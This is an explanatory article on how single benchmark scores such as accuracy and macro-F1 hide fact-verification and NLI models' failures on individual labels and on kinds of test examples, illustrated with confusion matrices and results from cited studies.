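# What a single benchmark score hides: failures by label and by how test examples were built

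## Three-way labels and the scores computed from them

One version of a Wikipedia sentence supports the claim that Toyota has sold more than 5 million cars of its Prius family, because it puts sales at 5.264 million. An earlier version refutes the claim, because it puts sales at 4.7 million. If the sentence gave no figures and only ranked the Prius family first in worldwide hybrid sales, it would still be about Prius sales but would neither support nor refute the claim. The first two versions come from a real edit, one of more than 100,000 fact-changing Wikipedia edits that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* to test whether models respond to changes in the evidence.

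In fact verification, a model receives a claim and some evidence and usually returns one of three labels: SUPPORT, REFUTE or NEI ("not enough information"). *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of this kind, with 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences and other annotators then checked against Wikipedia. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) lists one medical dataset with four labels and another with five. The extra labels are for claims that the evidence partly supports or partly refutes.

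*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) stresses that NEI describes the pair of claim and evidence, not the claim itself. Toyota either has or has not sold the cars, but the label depends on which sentence the model is given. The same is true of the other two labels. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a system over COVID-19 research abstracts, and it returned one passage as supporting the claim that patients respond well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir and another as refuting it. Their dataset of scientific claims, SciFact, therefore labels each pair of claim and abstract, not whether the claim is true overall.

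The boundary between REFUTED and NEI is partly a matter of convention. Given evidence that Shakira is a Colombian singer, many people would call the claim "Shakira is Canadian" refuted. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to choose NEI in this case, because a person can hold two citizenships, and to keep REFUTED for more explicit evidence, such as a sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship.

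Natural language inference (NLI) is set up in nearly the same way. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford NLI corpus, which has 570,152 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

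Entailment corresponds to SUPPORT, contradiction to REFUTE and neutral to NEI. The main difference is that an NLI model is given its premise, usually a single sentence, while a full fact verification system must first find its evidence in a large collection. NLI also has a version of the Shakira problem. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, and is neutral otherwise. Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to one photographed scene to reduce this ambiguity, but their annotators still agreed least on neutral. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

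### The confusion matrix and the scores for each label

Researchers score a model by running it on test examples with known labels and counting the outcomes in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each predicted label. (Some authors swap rows and columns.) The counts below come from a teaching example in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), with its classes A, B and C renamed as fact-verification labels.

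| True label | Predicted SUPPORT | Predicted REFUTE | Predicted NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| REFUTE | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| NEI | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 34 | 12 | 100 |

The diagonal cells count the 80 correct answers, and each of the other cells counts one kind of mistake. For instance, the bottom left cell counts the four NEI examples that the model labelled SUPPORT. Four out of 20 gives a false support rate of 20%.

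Recall looks along a row. Of the 20 examples that are truly NEI the model found 10, so its recall on NEI is 10/20, or 0.500. Precision looks down a column: the model answered NEI 12 times and was right 10 times, which makes 10/12, or 0.833. A model can easily get one of these high at the expense of the other, for example by answering NEI only when it is nearly certain. F1 combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value:

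$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For NEI that comes to 0.625, somewhat below the ordinary average of 0.667. If either precision or recall is zero, so is F1.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 45/54 = 0.833 | 45/50 = 0.900 | 0.865 |
| REFUTE | 25/34 = 0.735 | 25/30 = 0.833 | 0.781 |
| NEI | 10/12 = 0.833 | 10/20 = 0.500 | 0.625 |

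Nine numbers are awkward to rank models by, so most papers lead with a single one. There are three common choices.

- Accuracy is the share of all examples that the model got right, here 80/100 = 0.800. Some papers print it as "micro-F1", which is the same number whenever each example has exactly one label.
- Weighted F1 averages the three F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is: 0.50 × 0.865 + 0.30 × 0.781 + 0.20 × 0.625 = 0.792.
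- Macro-F1 averages them with equal weights: (0.865 + 0.781 + 0.625) / 3 = 0.757.

Macro-F1 is the lowest of the three scores because the model's worst label, NEI, is also the rarest. NEI has a fifth of the weight in weighted F1 but a third in macro-F1.

### Why researchers choose macro-F1

If a test set has equally many examples of each label, accuracy does the job well enough, since it then equals the plain average of the three recalls. FEVER and SciFact both have such test sets, with 3,333 and 100 claims per label, although their training data are lopsided (FEVER's has 80,035 SUPPORTED claims and only 29,775 REFUTED ones). Many other test sets are as uneven as the material they come from. In the one that Schuster and colleagues released, NEI pairs are 7,268 out of about 55,000, so they decide some 13% of a model's accuracy. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of systems that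 check whether a cited source backs up the sentence citing it, *Understanding before verifying* (2026)

 has macro-F1 as its main score for this reason: accurate citations dominate its data.

In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) assembled 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, of which 858 are labelled Support, 152 Contradict and 1,025 Not Enough Evidence. The study includes a model that always answers "Not Enough Evidence", which has an accuracy of 50.4% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22. On that label, its recall is perfect and its precision is 0.504, so its F1 is 0.67. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero because it never predicts them, and macro-F1 is the average of the three scores. Guessing uniformly at random would raise macro-F1 to about 0.30 but lower accuracy to 33%.

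The choice of score can also change the ranking of models that do work. In the same study, the language model Llama 3.1 8B was slightly ahead of Qwen3 8B on accuracy, 81.1% to 80.8%, but well behind on macro-F1, 0.720 to 0.794. Most of that gap comes from the 152 Contradict claims, of which Qwen3 identified 80% and Llama 39%. These claims make up only 7.5% of the benchmark, but their F1 counts for a third of the macro-F1. The drawback is that a handful of odd examples in a rare label can shift the whole score, because one Contradict claim changes the recall of its label almost seven times as much as one Not Enough Evidence claim changes the recall of its own.

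Papers seldom justify their choice of metric in this much detail. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that 73.8% gave no reason for their metric or only a stock phrase. Papers that do give reasons tend to mention imbalanced labels or a wish to weight all labels equally. Macro-F1 only partly achieves equal weighting, since a label's precision still depends on how common the other labels are.

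### Two formulas with one name

There is a further complication, which is that "macro-F1" can mean two different calculations. One is the mean of the labels' F1 scores, as above. The other first averages precision over the labels, then averages recall, and takes the F1 of those two averages. With $P_i$ and $R_i$ for the precision and recall of label $i$, $n$ for the number of labels, and bars for averages over labels:

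$$\text{mean of F1s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} \qquad\qquad \text{F1 of means} = \frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

In the small matrix, mean precision is 0.801 and mean recall 0.744, so the second formula gives 0.772 where the first gave 0.757. A difference of that size is easy to overlook. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second is never lower than the first, that the two agree only when precision equals recall on every label, and that they can lie up to 0.5 apart. (With three labels the limit is 0.444.)

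The large gaps arise when a model predicts one label too often and another too rarely. The first label then has high recall and low precision, and the second has low recall and high precision. Both labels have low F1 scores, but averaging precision and recall across labels before computing F1 lets the high precision of one label offset the low precision of the other. One example in Opitz and Burst has two labels, with 100 correct answers on each and 10,000 errors that all mistake one label for the other in the same direction. The model is right about 2% of the time. The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is 0.505.

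The two formulas can also rank the same systems differently. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one label raises the F1 of means from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of F1s from 0.49 to 0.48.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf NLI model whose results come close to the extreme pattern. It found 89% of the Contradict claims at a precision of 0.15, and 5% of the Not Enough Evidence claims at a precision of 0.69. They report a macro-F1 of 0.316, the mean of the per-label F1s. The other formula, applied to their mean precision and recall, gives 0.498. Both formulas rank their seven systems in the same order, but a reader comparing the 0.316 with a score from another paper would need to know which formula that paper used.

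Often readers cannot tell which version of macro-F1 a paper used. Only 23.8% of the overview papers that Opitz examined print a formula, and at least one competing team tuned its system for one version without knowing that the organizers would rank by the other. Both versions remain in use. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark that checks claims against databases, gives the formula for the mean of F1s and also reports precision, recall and F1 for each label. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), an engineering survey, defines macro-F1 as the F1 of means. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of F1s because lopsided errors inflate it far less. It is also the more common definition.

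These scores don't distinguish test examples by how they were built, such as by asking a worker for a false caption or by pairing a claim with a passage from a search engine. Examples built in different ways can also share a label. Qiu and colleagues point out that the label NEI can cover an empty evidence field, an off-topic passage, and a closely related sentence that doesn't settle the claim.

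## When a model fails on one label

Suppose a model judges every supported and refuted claim correctly but never answers NEI. On a test set with 100 examples of each label, it gets 200 of 300 right, an accuracy of 0.667. Its macro-F1 depends on how it divides the 100 NEI examples between the other two labels.

If the model labels all 100 NEI examples as SUPPORT, it answers SUPPORT 200 times and is right 100 times. Its precision on SUPPORT is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.667. It makes no mistakes on REFUTE, so its F1 on that label is 1. Its F1 on NEI is zero.

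$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{0.667 + 1 + 0}{3} = 0.556$$

If the NEI examples split evenly between the other two labels, each has a precision of 100/150 and an F1 of 0.8, and macro-F1 is 0.533. Uneven splits give a macro-F1 between 0.533 and 0.556, and any further mistake lowers it. So when each label has the same number of examples, a model that never predicts one of the three labels can score at most 0.556.

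A model can also get 0.556 by recognizing about 56 of the 100 examples of each label and spreading its mistakes evenly over the other two labels.

| | Never answers NEI | Mediocre on every label |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on SUPPORT | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| F1 on REFUTE | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| F1 on NEI | 0.000 | 0.556 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Accuracy | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| False support rate | 100% | 22% |

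The model that never answers NEI would be excellent at sorting claims for which somebody has already found decisive evidence. But it would report a claim as supported whenever the search for evidence turned up nothing useful. The mediocre model would do so in about a fifth of those cases. The two models have equal macro-F1, and the one that never answers NEI has higher accuracy.

The maximum macro-F1 is higher when the missing label is rarer, but with three labels it can never exceed 0.667, because one of the three F1 scores is zero. On the 2,035 claims that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues assembled, a model that never answered Contradict but made no other mistakes would have an accuracy of 92.5% and a macro-F1 of up to 0.644. Mistral 7B, one of the language models they tested, scored 0.639, so a reader couldn't rule out from that score alone that it never recognizes a contradicted claim.

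By the same reasoning, if macro-F1 is $m$, the worst of the three labels has an F1 of at least $3m - 2$, since the other two can contribute at most 1 each. A macro-F1 of 0.9 therefore guarantees at least 0.7 on every label, while 0.75 guarantees only 0.25. At 0.667 or below there is no guarantee, and many published results in fact verification are in that range.

### Why macro-F1 still depends on the label mix

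Opitz examined what treating all labels equally could mean by defining five properties that a metric may or may not have:

- Monotonicity: one more correct answer never lowers the score, and one more wrong answer never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the score can react differently to examples of different labels.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per label.
- Prevalence invariance: the score stays the same when a label becomes more or less common, as long as the model treats the examples of each label as before.
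- Chance correction: guessing without reading the input has a known maximum score, which depends only on the number of labels.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro-F1 (mean of F1s) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
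| Macro-F1 (F1 of means) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Only macro recall, the plain average of the labels' recalls, has all five. Macro-F1 does give each label's F1 the same weight, but it isn't prevalence-invariant, because each F1 partly depends on how many examples the other labels have. This is easiest to see with F1 written in counts:

$$F1_i = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers on label } i}{\text{times the model predicted } i + \text{true examples of } i}$$

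A model's SUPPORT predictions include the REFUTE and NEI examples it mislabels as SUPPORT. If the test set has more NEI examples, more of them are mislabeled this way, and the F1 of SUPPORT falls even though the model handles supported claims exactly as before. The table below shows the extreme case, the model that labels every NEI example SUPPORT. Each row has 100 SUPPORT and 100 REFUTE examples, and only the number of NEI examples changes.

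| NEI examples | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 300 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.467 |

Macro recall doesn't change, because it equals the accuracy the model would have if all labels were equally common. Macro-F1 falls by almost a third from the top row to the bottom row. Two papers that tested this model on data with different label proportions would report quite different scores.

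Macro recall and macro-F1 also have different chance levels. With three labels, blind guessing has an expected macro recall of one third, no matter how often it picks each label. Its expected macro-F1 is at most one third, which it reaches when it picks each label as often as that label occurs in the test set.

Macro recall can also hide a failed label. A score of 0.667 can mean perfect recall on two labels and zero on the third, or two-thirds recall on all three. Opitz describes a variant that distinguishes these cases, the geometric mean, which multiplies the three recalls and takes the cube root. It keeps all five properties and is zero if any recall is zero.

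The choice of metric can change how systems rank. In a 2017 SemEval competition, 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, and the organizers ranked them by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three labels. The fifth-place system had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, the highest accuracy of the top eight, and a slightly better geometric mean than that winner. When Opitz ranked all 37 systems by their recall on one label, the order barely correlated with the order under any other metric, with a rank correlation of at most 0.14.

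### Three language models and one rare label

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested three language models without training them on the task. They gave all three the same prompt and, for each claim, the same five retrieved sentences. The models scored similarly on two labels but very differently on the third.

| Model | F1 on Support | F1 on Contradict | F1 on Not Enough Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
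| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.720 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.639 |

Llama and Mistral also went wrong on Contradict in different ways. Llama's most common error was answering "Not Enough Evidence", which it did for 61 of the 152 contradicted claims; it answered "Support" for 32. Mistral answered "Support" for 57, more than the roughly 41 it got right. Qwen made that mistake only twice. The difference matters to a fact-checker because "Not Enough Evidence" leaves the claim open, while "Support" endorses a claim that the evidence contradicts.

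Mistral was also the most likely to find support where there was none. Its false support rate was 17%, compared with 6% for Llama and 3% for Qwen. But Qwen's caution led it to wrongly answer "Not Enough Evidence" for a third of the claims labeled Support.

In this comparison, all the Contradict claims come from SciFact and all the Not Enough Evidence claims come from CliniFact, a clinical dataset, so some of the apparent difficulty with a label may come from the dataset.

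### Perfect precision on a label the model almost never uses

In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) compared ways of choosing evidence for claims about short videos. They collected 195 videos, mostly from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and wrote a claim for each. The available evidence consists of about 28 items per video, including descriptions of frames, pieces of the speech transcript and web search results. It supports 97 of the claims, refutes 39 and is insufficient for 59. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave the verdicts in the main experiment.

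In one method, the model picks its own evidence and gives its verdict in the same step. The model answered "insufficient" for only three videos. All three answers were correct, so its precision on that label is 1.000, but 59 videos had that label, so its recall is only 0.051. Of the seven methods in the main comparison, this one had the highest accuracy (57.4%) and the lowest macro-F1 (0.453).

Another method, which gives the model the five most relevant items, had nearly the same macro-F1 (0.459 against 0.453). Its F1 was higher on "insufficient" (0.354 against 0.097) but lower on "supported" (0.627 against 0.706) and "refuted" (0.395 against 0.556). Anyone choosing between the methods would need to know which kind of mistake does more harm.

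The two macro-F1 formulas also rank the self-selecting method very differently. Chen and colleagues use the mean of F1s, which puts it last of the seven. The F1 of means would put it first, at 0.595, because those three correct answers contribute a precision of 1.000 to the average. The same thing happens in the 300-example thought experiment. If the model that otherwise never answers NEI gets a single NEI example right, the mean of F1s rises from 0.556 to 0.563, but the F1 of means rises from 0.571 to 0.743.

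Differences on one label can also be easier to detect than differences in the average. Chen and colleagues took a method that adds evidence item by item until the model judges it sufficient, and added a rule to answer "insufficient" if the candidates run out first. Macro-F1 rose from 0.469 to 0.510, but with only 195 videos, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.02 to +0.10, so the increase could be noise. On the "insufficient" label alone, F1 rose from 0.253 to 0.383, with an interval of +0.03 to +0.23 for the change. With the newer GPT-5.5 as the judge, the same rule raised F1 on that label from 0.407 to 0.508.

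A higher F1 on the weak label doesn't always mean the model has improved. Withholding the search results from the version without the new rule raised its F1 on "insufficient" from 0.253 to 0.453, but the model was answering "insufficient" for 153 of the 195 videos, and its F1 on "supported" dropped from 0.654 to 0.096.

### A label that hardly any system can predict

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the same systems on four datasets. The systems range from logistic regression on word frequencies to the winner and runner-up of a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Two of the datasets, AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, have the usual three labels and a fourth, Conflicting Evidence, for claims with evidence on both sides. A model that never uses one of the four labels can score up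 to 0.75.

F1 on Conflicting Evidence ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. Random guessing gets about 0.14 on AVeriTeC and 0.13 on ClimateFEVER, and only four of the ten systems beat it on AVeriTeC and two on ClimateFEVER. Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved evidence labelled 70.8% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly but did not beat random guessing on Conflicting Evidence. Its F1 was 0.82 on refuted claims, 0.71 on supported ones, 0.20 on NEI and zero on Conflicting Evidence, for a macro-F1 of 0.432.

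The label itself may cause some of the errors. In AVeriTeC, it covers both evidence that contradicts itself and claims that cherry-pick their evidence, which Usmanova and colleagues think makes consistent annotation difficult. They also had two AI models review 40 errors from the four datasets, and both attributed 38% of the errors to a wrong or debatable label. The sample is small, but it suggests that an F1 near zero can reflect a badly defined label as well as a weak model.

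The clearest near-tie is on SciFact, which has three labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.393 on macro-F1, and a logistic regression on word frequencies scored 0.396. Both were given only the claim, without any evidence.

| System (claim only) | F1 on Supports | F1 on Refutes | F1 on NEI | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.642 | 0.409 | 0.128 | 0.393 |
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.194 | 0.628 | 0.396 |

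Most likely, Llama relied on biology from its training data and rarely predicted NEI when given no evidence, while the regression model tended to predict NEI. The averages don't show this difference.

Rankings changed with both the metric and the dataset. AIC CTU won the AVeriTeC competition ahead of SANCTUARY. It also led in this study on the competition's own score, which measures whether a system's evidence matches the annotators' evidence (0.536 to 0.220). SANCTUARY predicted the labels better, with a macro-F1 of 0.482 to AIC CTU's 0.371. On ClimateFEVER, AIC CTU had the higher accuracy (45.2% to 44.6%) and SANCTUARY the higher macro-F1 (0.389 to 0.336). SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact, at 0.700, but it scored 0.315, slightly below random guessing, on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

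The per-label scores help explain AIC CTU's macro-F1 of 0.482 on SciFact. Its F1 was 0.74 on Supports but only 0.18 on NEI. Llama 70B with retrieved evidence had a lower macro-F1, 0.449, but a higher F1 on NEI, 0.53, so it would have been the better choice for a user who mainly wanted to know when evidence was missing.

Usmanova and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It reached 87.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.712 when given the annotators' own evidence. The 16-point gap between the two scores suggests that it too was weaker on the rare labels, but they report only these averages for this test, so readers can't tell which labels those were.

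### The same average from opposite weaknesses

The numerical-claims task of CheckThat! 2025, another fact-checking competition, has the labels True, False and Conflicting, but no NEI. Conflicting covers claims that are partly right or have ambiguous evidence. According to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), 58% of the English claims are False, 23% Conflicting and 19% True.

Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, entered Llama 3.1 8B in several versions. Some were only prompted, and others were fine-tuned, meaning that they had further training on the task's own examples. These are three of their results on the test set:

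| Version | F1 on True | F1 on False | F1 on Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, full document | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned, full document | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, three sentences picked by keyword | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The prompted model almost never identified a Conflicting claim. Fine-tuning it on full documents helped it identify more of them but reduced its F1 on True by almost half, so its macro-F1 stayed about the same. The version in the bottom row has the highest macro-F1, but its F1 on Conflicting is a third of that in the row above. The scores on False aren't reassuring either, because always answering "False" would earn an F1 of 0.73 on that label if the test set has the same mix of labels as the English data overall.

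Conflicting has been the hard label since *QuanTemp* (2024) introduced the dataset behind this task. The best F1 on Conflicting was then 47.33 out of 100. *QuanTemp* attributes the difficulty to partly incorrect claims needing different evidence for their different parts. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* adds that the label includes verdicts such as "mostly true", and that True and Conflicting claims often overlap in a plot of claims by similarity of wording and meaning.

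Scores for each label also let readers check the reported average. On their validation data, Anik and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.899, 0.930 and 0.823 for the version fine-tuned on full documents, and a macro-F1 of 0.945. The mean of the three scores is 0.884, and no average of them could exceed 0.930. Usmanova and colleagues' ClimateCheck results have a similar mismatch, with SANCTUARY's three F1 scores averaging 0.510 but its macro-F1 reported as 0.315.

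### What macro-F1 exposes and what it leaves open

Macro-F1 is meant to expose failures like these. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026), for example, uses it so that no system can score well by always predicting the majority label.

Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels equally, often reveals when a model fails on one label. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), one method kept predicting the common topic "earn" when tagging Reuters news stories, which can have several topics each. Its micro-F1, which pools the counts of all topics, was 41.6 out of 100, but its macro-F1 was only 10.9. A method that stopped over-predicting "earn" raised macro-F1 to 38.2 and left micro-F1 almost unchanged. In MiniVer-V, the method that almost never answered "insufficient" ranked first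 by accuracy but last by macro-F1.

A failed label lowers macro-F1, but mediocre results on every label can produce the same score. Macro-F1 doesn't show which label failed or what the model predicted for that label's examples instead.

The F1 of each label shows which label a model fails on, but not whether the model uses that label too often or too rarely, because the formula adds predicted and true examples together. Precision and recall show which it is. Opitz recommends that papers with few labels report the recall of each one, because recall carries over better to data with a different label mix. With an estimate of the new mix and a count of the model's answers, a reader can also work out the model's precision there, assuming the examples are no harder than before.

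Precision and recall for every label don't determine how often a model mistakes one particular label for another. In the 100-example teaching matrix, the model labelled four of the 20 NEI examples SUPPORT. In the matrix below, it labelled six of them SUPPORT, yet the totals and the precision and recall on all three labels are the same.

| True label | Predicted SUPPORT | Predicted REFUTE | Predicted NEI |
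|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| REFUTE | 3 | 25 | 2 |
| NEI | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The false support rate is 30% instead of 20%, but all nine per-label scores are the same. Only the confusion matrix shows the difference, and for three labels it also has just nine numbers.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) presents a procedure for examining failures on individual labels when language models label texts for social scientists according to a codebook, the written rules for each category. The procedure selects the label with the lowest F1, if it is clearly the lowest, and the label with the largest gap between precision and recall. It then uses the confusion matrix to find which other labels the model confuses with these, and a researcher reads five to ten of the affected texts.

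Comparing a label's precision with its recall can show a problem that its F1 score hides. In a set of statements about European summits, the four labels had similar F1 scores, from 0.67 to 0.75, so none stood out. But the label "Descriptive" had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of only 0.59. The model gave this label to 70 statements, and 29 of them belonged under other labels.

Their other test case uses twelve labels to classify news reports of political violence in Pakistan. The weakest label was the leftover category "Other", which the codebook defined mainly by what it excluded. Tai and Li rewrote that entry and a neighbouring one, "Assassination", and on 1,045 new reports the F1 of "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, because each label is one-twelfth of the average and some others got worse. For example, recall on government attacks on civilians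 fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

A confusion matrix shows which labels a model gets wrong, but not why. When Tai and Li read the reports of government attacks on civilians that the model had mislabeled, they found nearly identical reports with different reference labels, so they did not change that part of the codebook. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined an NLI model's outputs with a rule that ignored the neutral probabilities. The resulting system put 978 of the 1,025 Not Enough Evidence claims under Support or Contradict, even though the model had given "neutral" more than 90% of the weight for 61.5% of those 978 claims.

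The score for a single label is also an average over every example with that label. Qiu and colleagues trained models that had an F1 of 1.000 on one kind of NEI example and 0.000 on another.

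## When a model fails on one kind of example within a label

A construction family is a group of test examples built by the same procedure. One family of NEI examples might pair each claim with a random passage, and another might pair it with a search result that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu and colleagues store the family as an extra field on every example, alongside the claim, evidence and label. They use this field only to split the data and sort the results, and never give it to the model.

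An example's family depends on how it was built, so a reader can't always identify the family from the text. If a random draw happened to pick the same passage as the search engine, the two examples would have identical text but belong to different families.

### Families and other ways of grouping examples

Examples with the same label can come from several families, but label and family coincide when each label has its own source. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a pool of 11,223 retinal photographs with seven possible labels. The photographs labelled diabetic retinopathy came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and the rest came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on image width could tell diabetic retinopathy from the other labels in 11,221 cases. For that label, breaking down the results by source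 would add nothing to a breakdown by label.

One family usually covers many topics. Random pairing mostly produces evidence on the wrong topic, and search engines sometimes do too. Two annotators checked 250 of Qiu and colleagues' examples whose evidence came from search results or cited papers. Of those that really were NEI, about 12% had evidence on an unrelated topic, so they look like random pairs even though they belong to the search and citation families.

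Difficulty depends on the model as well as the example. Random pairs count as easy NEI because their topics don't match, but the mismatch only helps a model that has learned to use it. A model that Qiu and colleagues trained on such pairs had an F1 of 0.995 on them. Another model, trained on examples with a fixed "no evidence" marker instead of a passage, had an F1 of 0.000 on the same pairs.

The way researchers collect data can make demographic groups overlap with families. For the Gender Shades study of commercial gender classifiers, researchers took portraits from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries to include both darker and lighter skin (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*). The portraits from Senegal's parliament are one family because they share a source, but they also differ from Iceland's in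 skin tone.

"Construction" here means how a test example was built, not a grammatical construction such as the passive. The two overlap if a program generates test sentences by turning active ones into passives. A passive sentence that a crowd worker happened to write would have the same grammar as the generated ones, but it wouldn't belong to their family because it was built differently.

### Two models with the same confusion matrix

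Take a test with 200 examples of each label. Of the NEI examples, 160 are easy and 40 are hard. Model A gets every easy one right and every hard one wrong. Model B gets 80% of each right, which makes 128 easy and 32 hard. Both answer SUPPORT when they miss an NEI example, and neither makes any other mistakes. They have the same confusion matrix:

| True label | Predicted SUPPORT | Predicted REFUTE | Predicted NEI |
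|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| REFUTE | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| NEI | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The F1 scores are 0.909, 1.000 and 0.889, so macro-F1 is 0.933. Accuracy is also 0.933, and the false support rate is 20%. Since the matrices are identical, any score computed from them is the same for each model. The difference appears only when the NEI row is split in two.

| NEI examples | Model A correct | Model B correct |
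|---|---|---|
| Easy (160) | 160 | 128 |
| Hard (40) | 0 | 32 |
| Total (200) | 160 | 160 |

When a passage is related to a claim but doesn't settle it, Model A labels the claim as supported every time, while Model B does so one time in five. Model A would still be safe to use wherever insufficient evidence is always easy to recognize.

If we test the same two models on the reverse mix, with 40 easy and 160 hard examples, Model A's recall on NEI falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and its macro-F1 falls from 0.933 to 0.683. Model B's scores don't change.

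### How family recalls combine

The number of correct answers on a label is the sum of the correct answers in its families. Dividing by the number of examples with that label gives

$$R = \sum_f w_f R_f$$

where $R$ is recall on the label, $R_f$ is recall on family $f$, and $w_f$ is the family's share of the label's examples. In words, recall on a label is the average of the family recalls, weighted by the test mix. For model A that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and for model B it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. As the share of easy examples varies, model A's recall always equals that share, while model B's stays at 0.8. The first test happened to have exactly the mix at which they tie.

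The false support rate combines in the same way, but F1 doesn't. If each NEI family is tested separately with the SUPPORT and REFUTE examples, model A has an NEI F1 of 1 on the easy family and 0 on the hard one. The weighted average of these scores is 0.8, but the model's F1 on all NEI examples together is 0.889. A family's F1 also depends on which SUPPORT and REFUTE examples are tested with it. Qiu and colleagues keep F1 comparable across families by testing each one with 76 SUPPORT and 40 REFUTE examples.

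Published medical results fit the identity closely. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested models that detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube, which also shows up on the X-ray. Of the 677 X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side, 507 showed a tube. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC is an average over the X-rays with the condition, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for X-rays with and without a tube, just as with recall, if both groups are compared with the same X-rays without the condition.

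| Model | AUC with tube (507) | AUC without tube (170) | Weighted average | Reported overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.767 | 0.601 | 0.725 | 0.726 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.892 | 0.831 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

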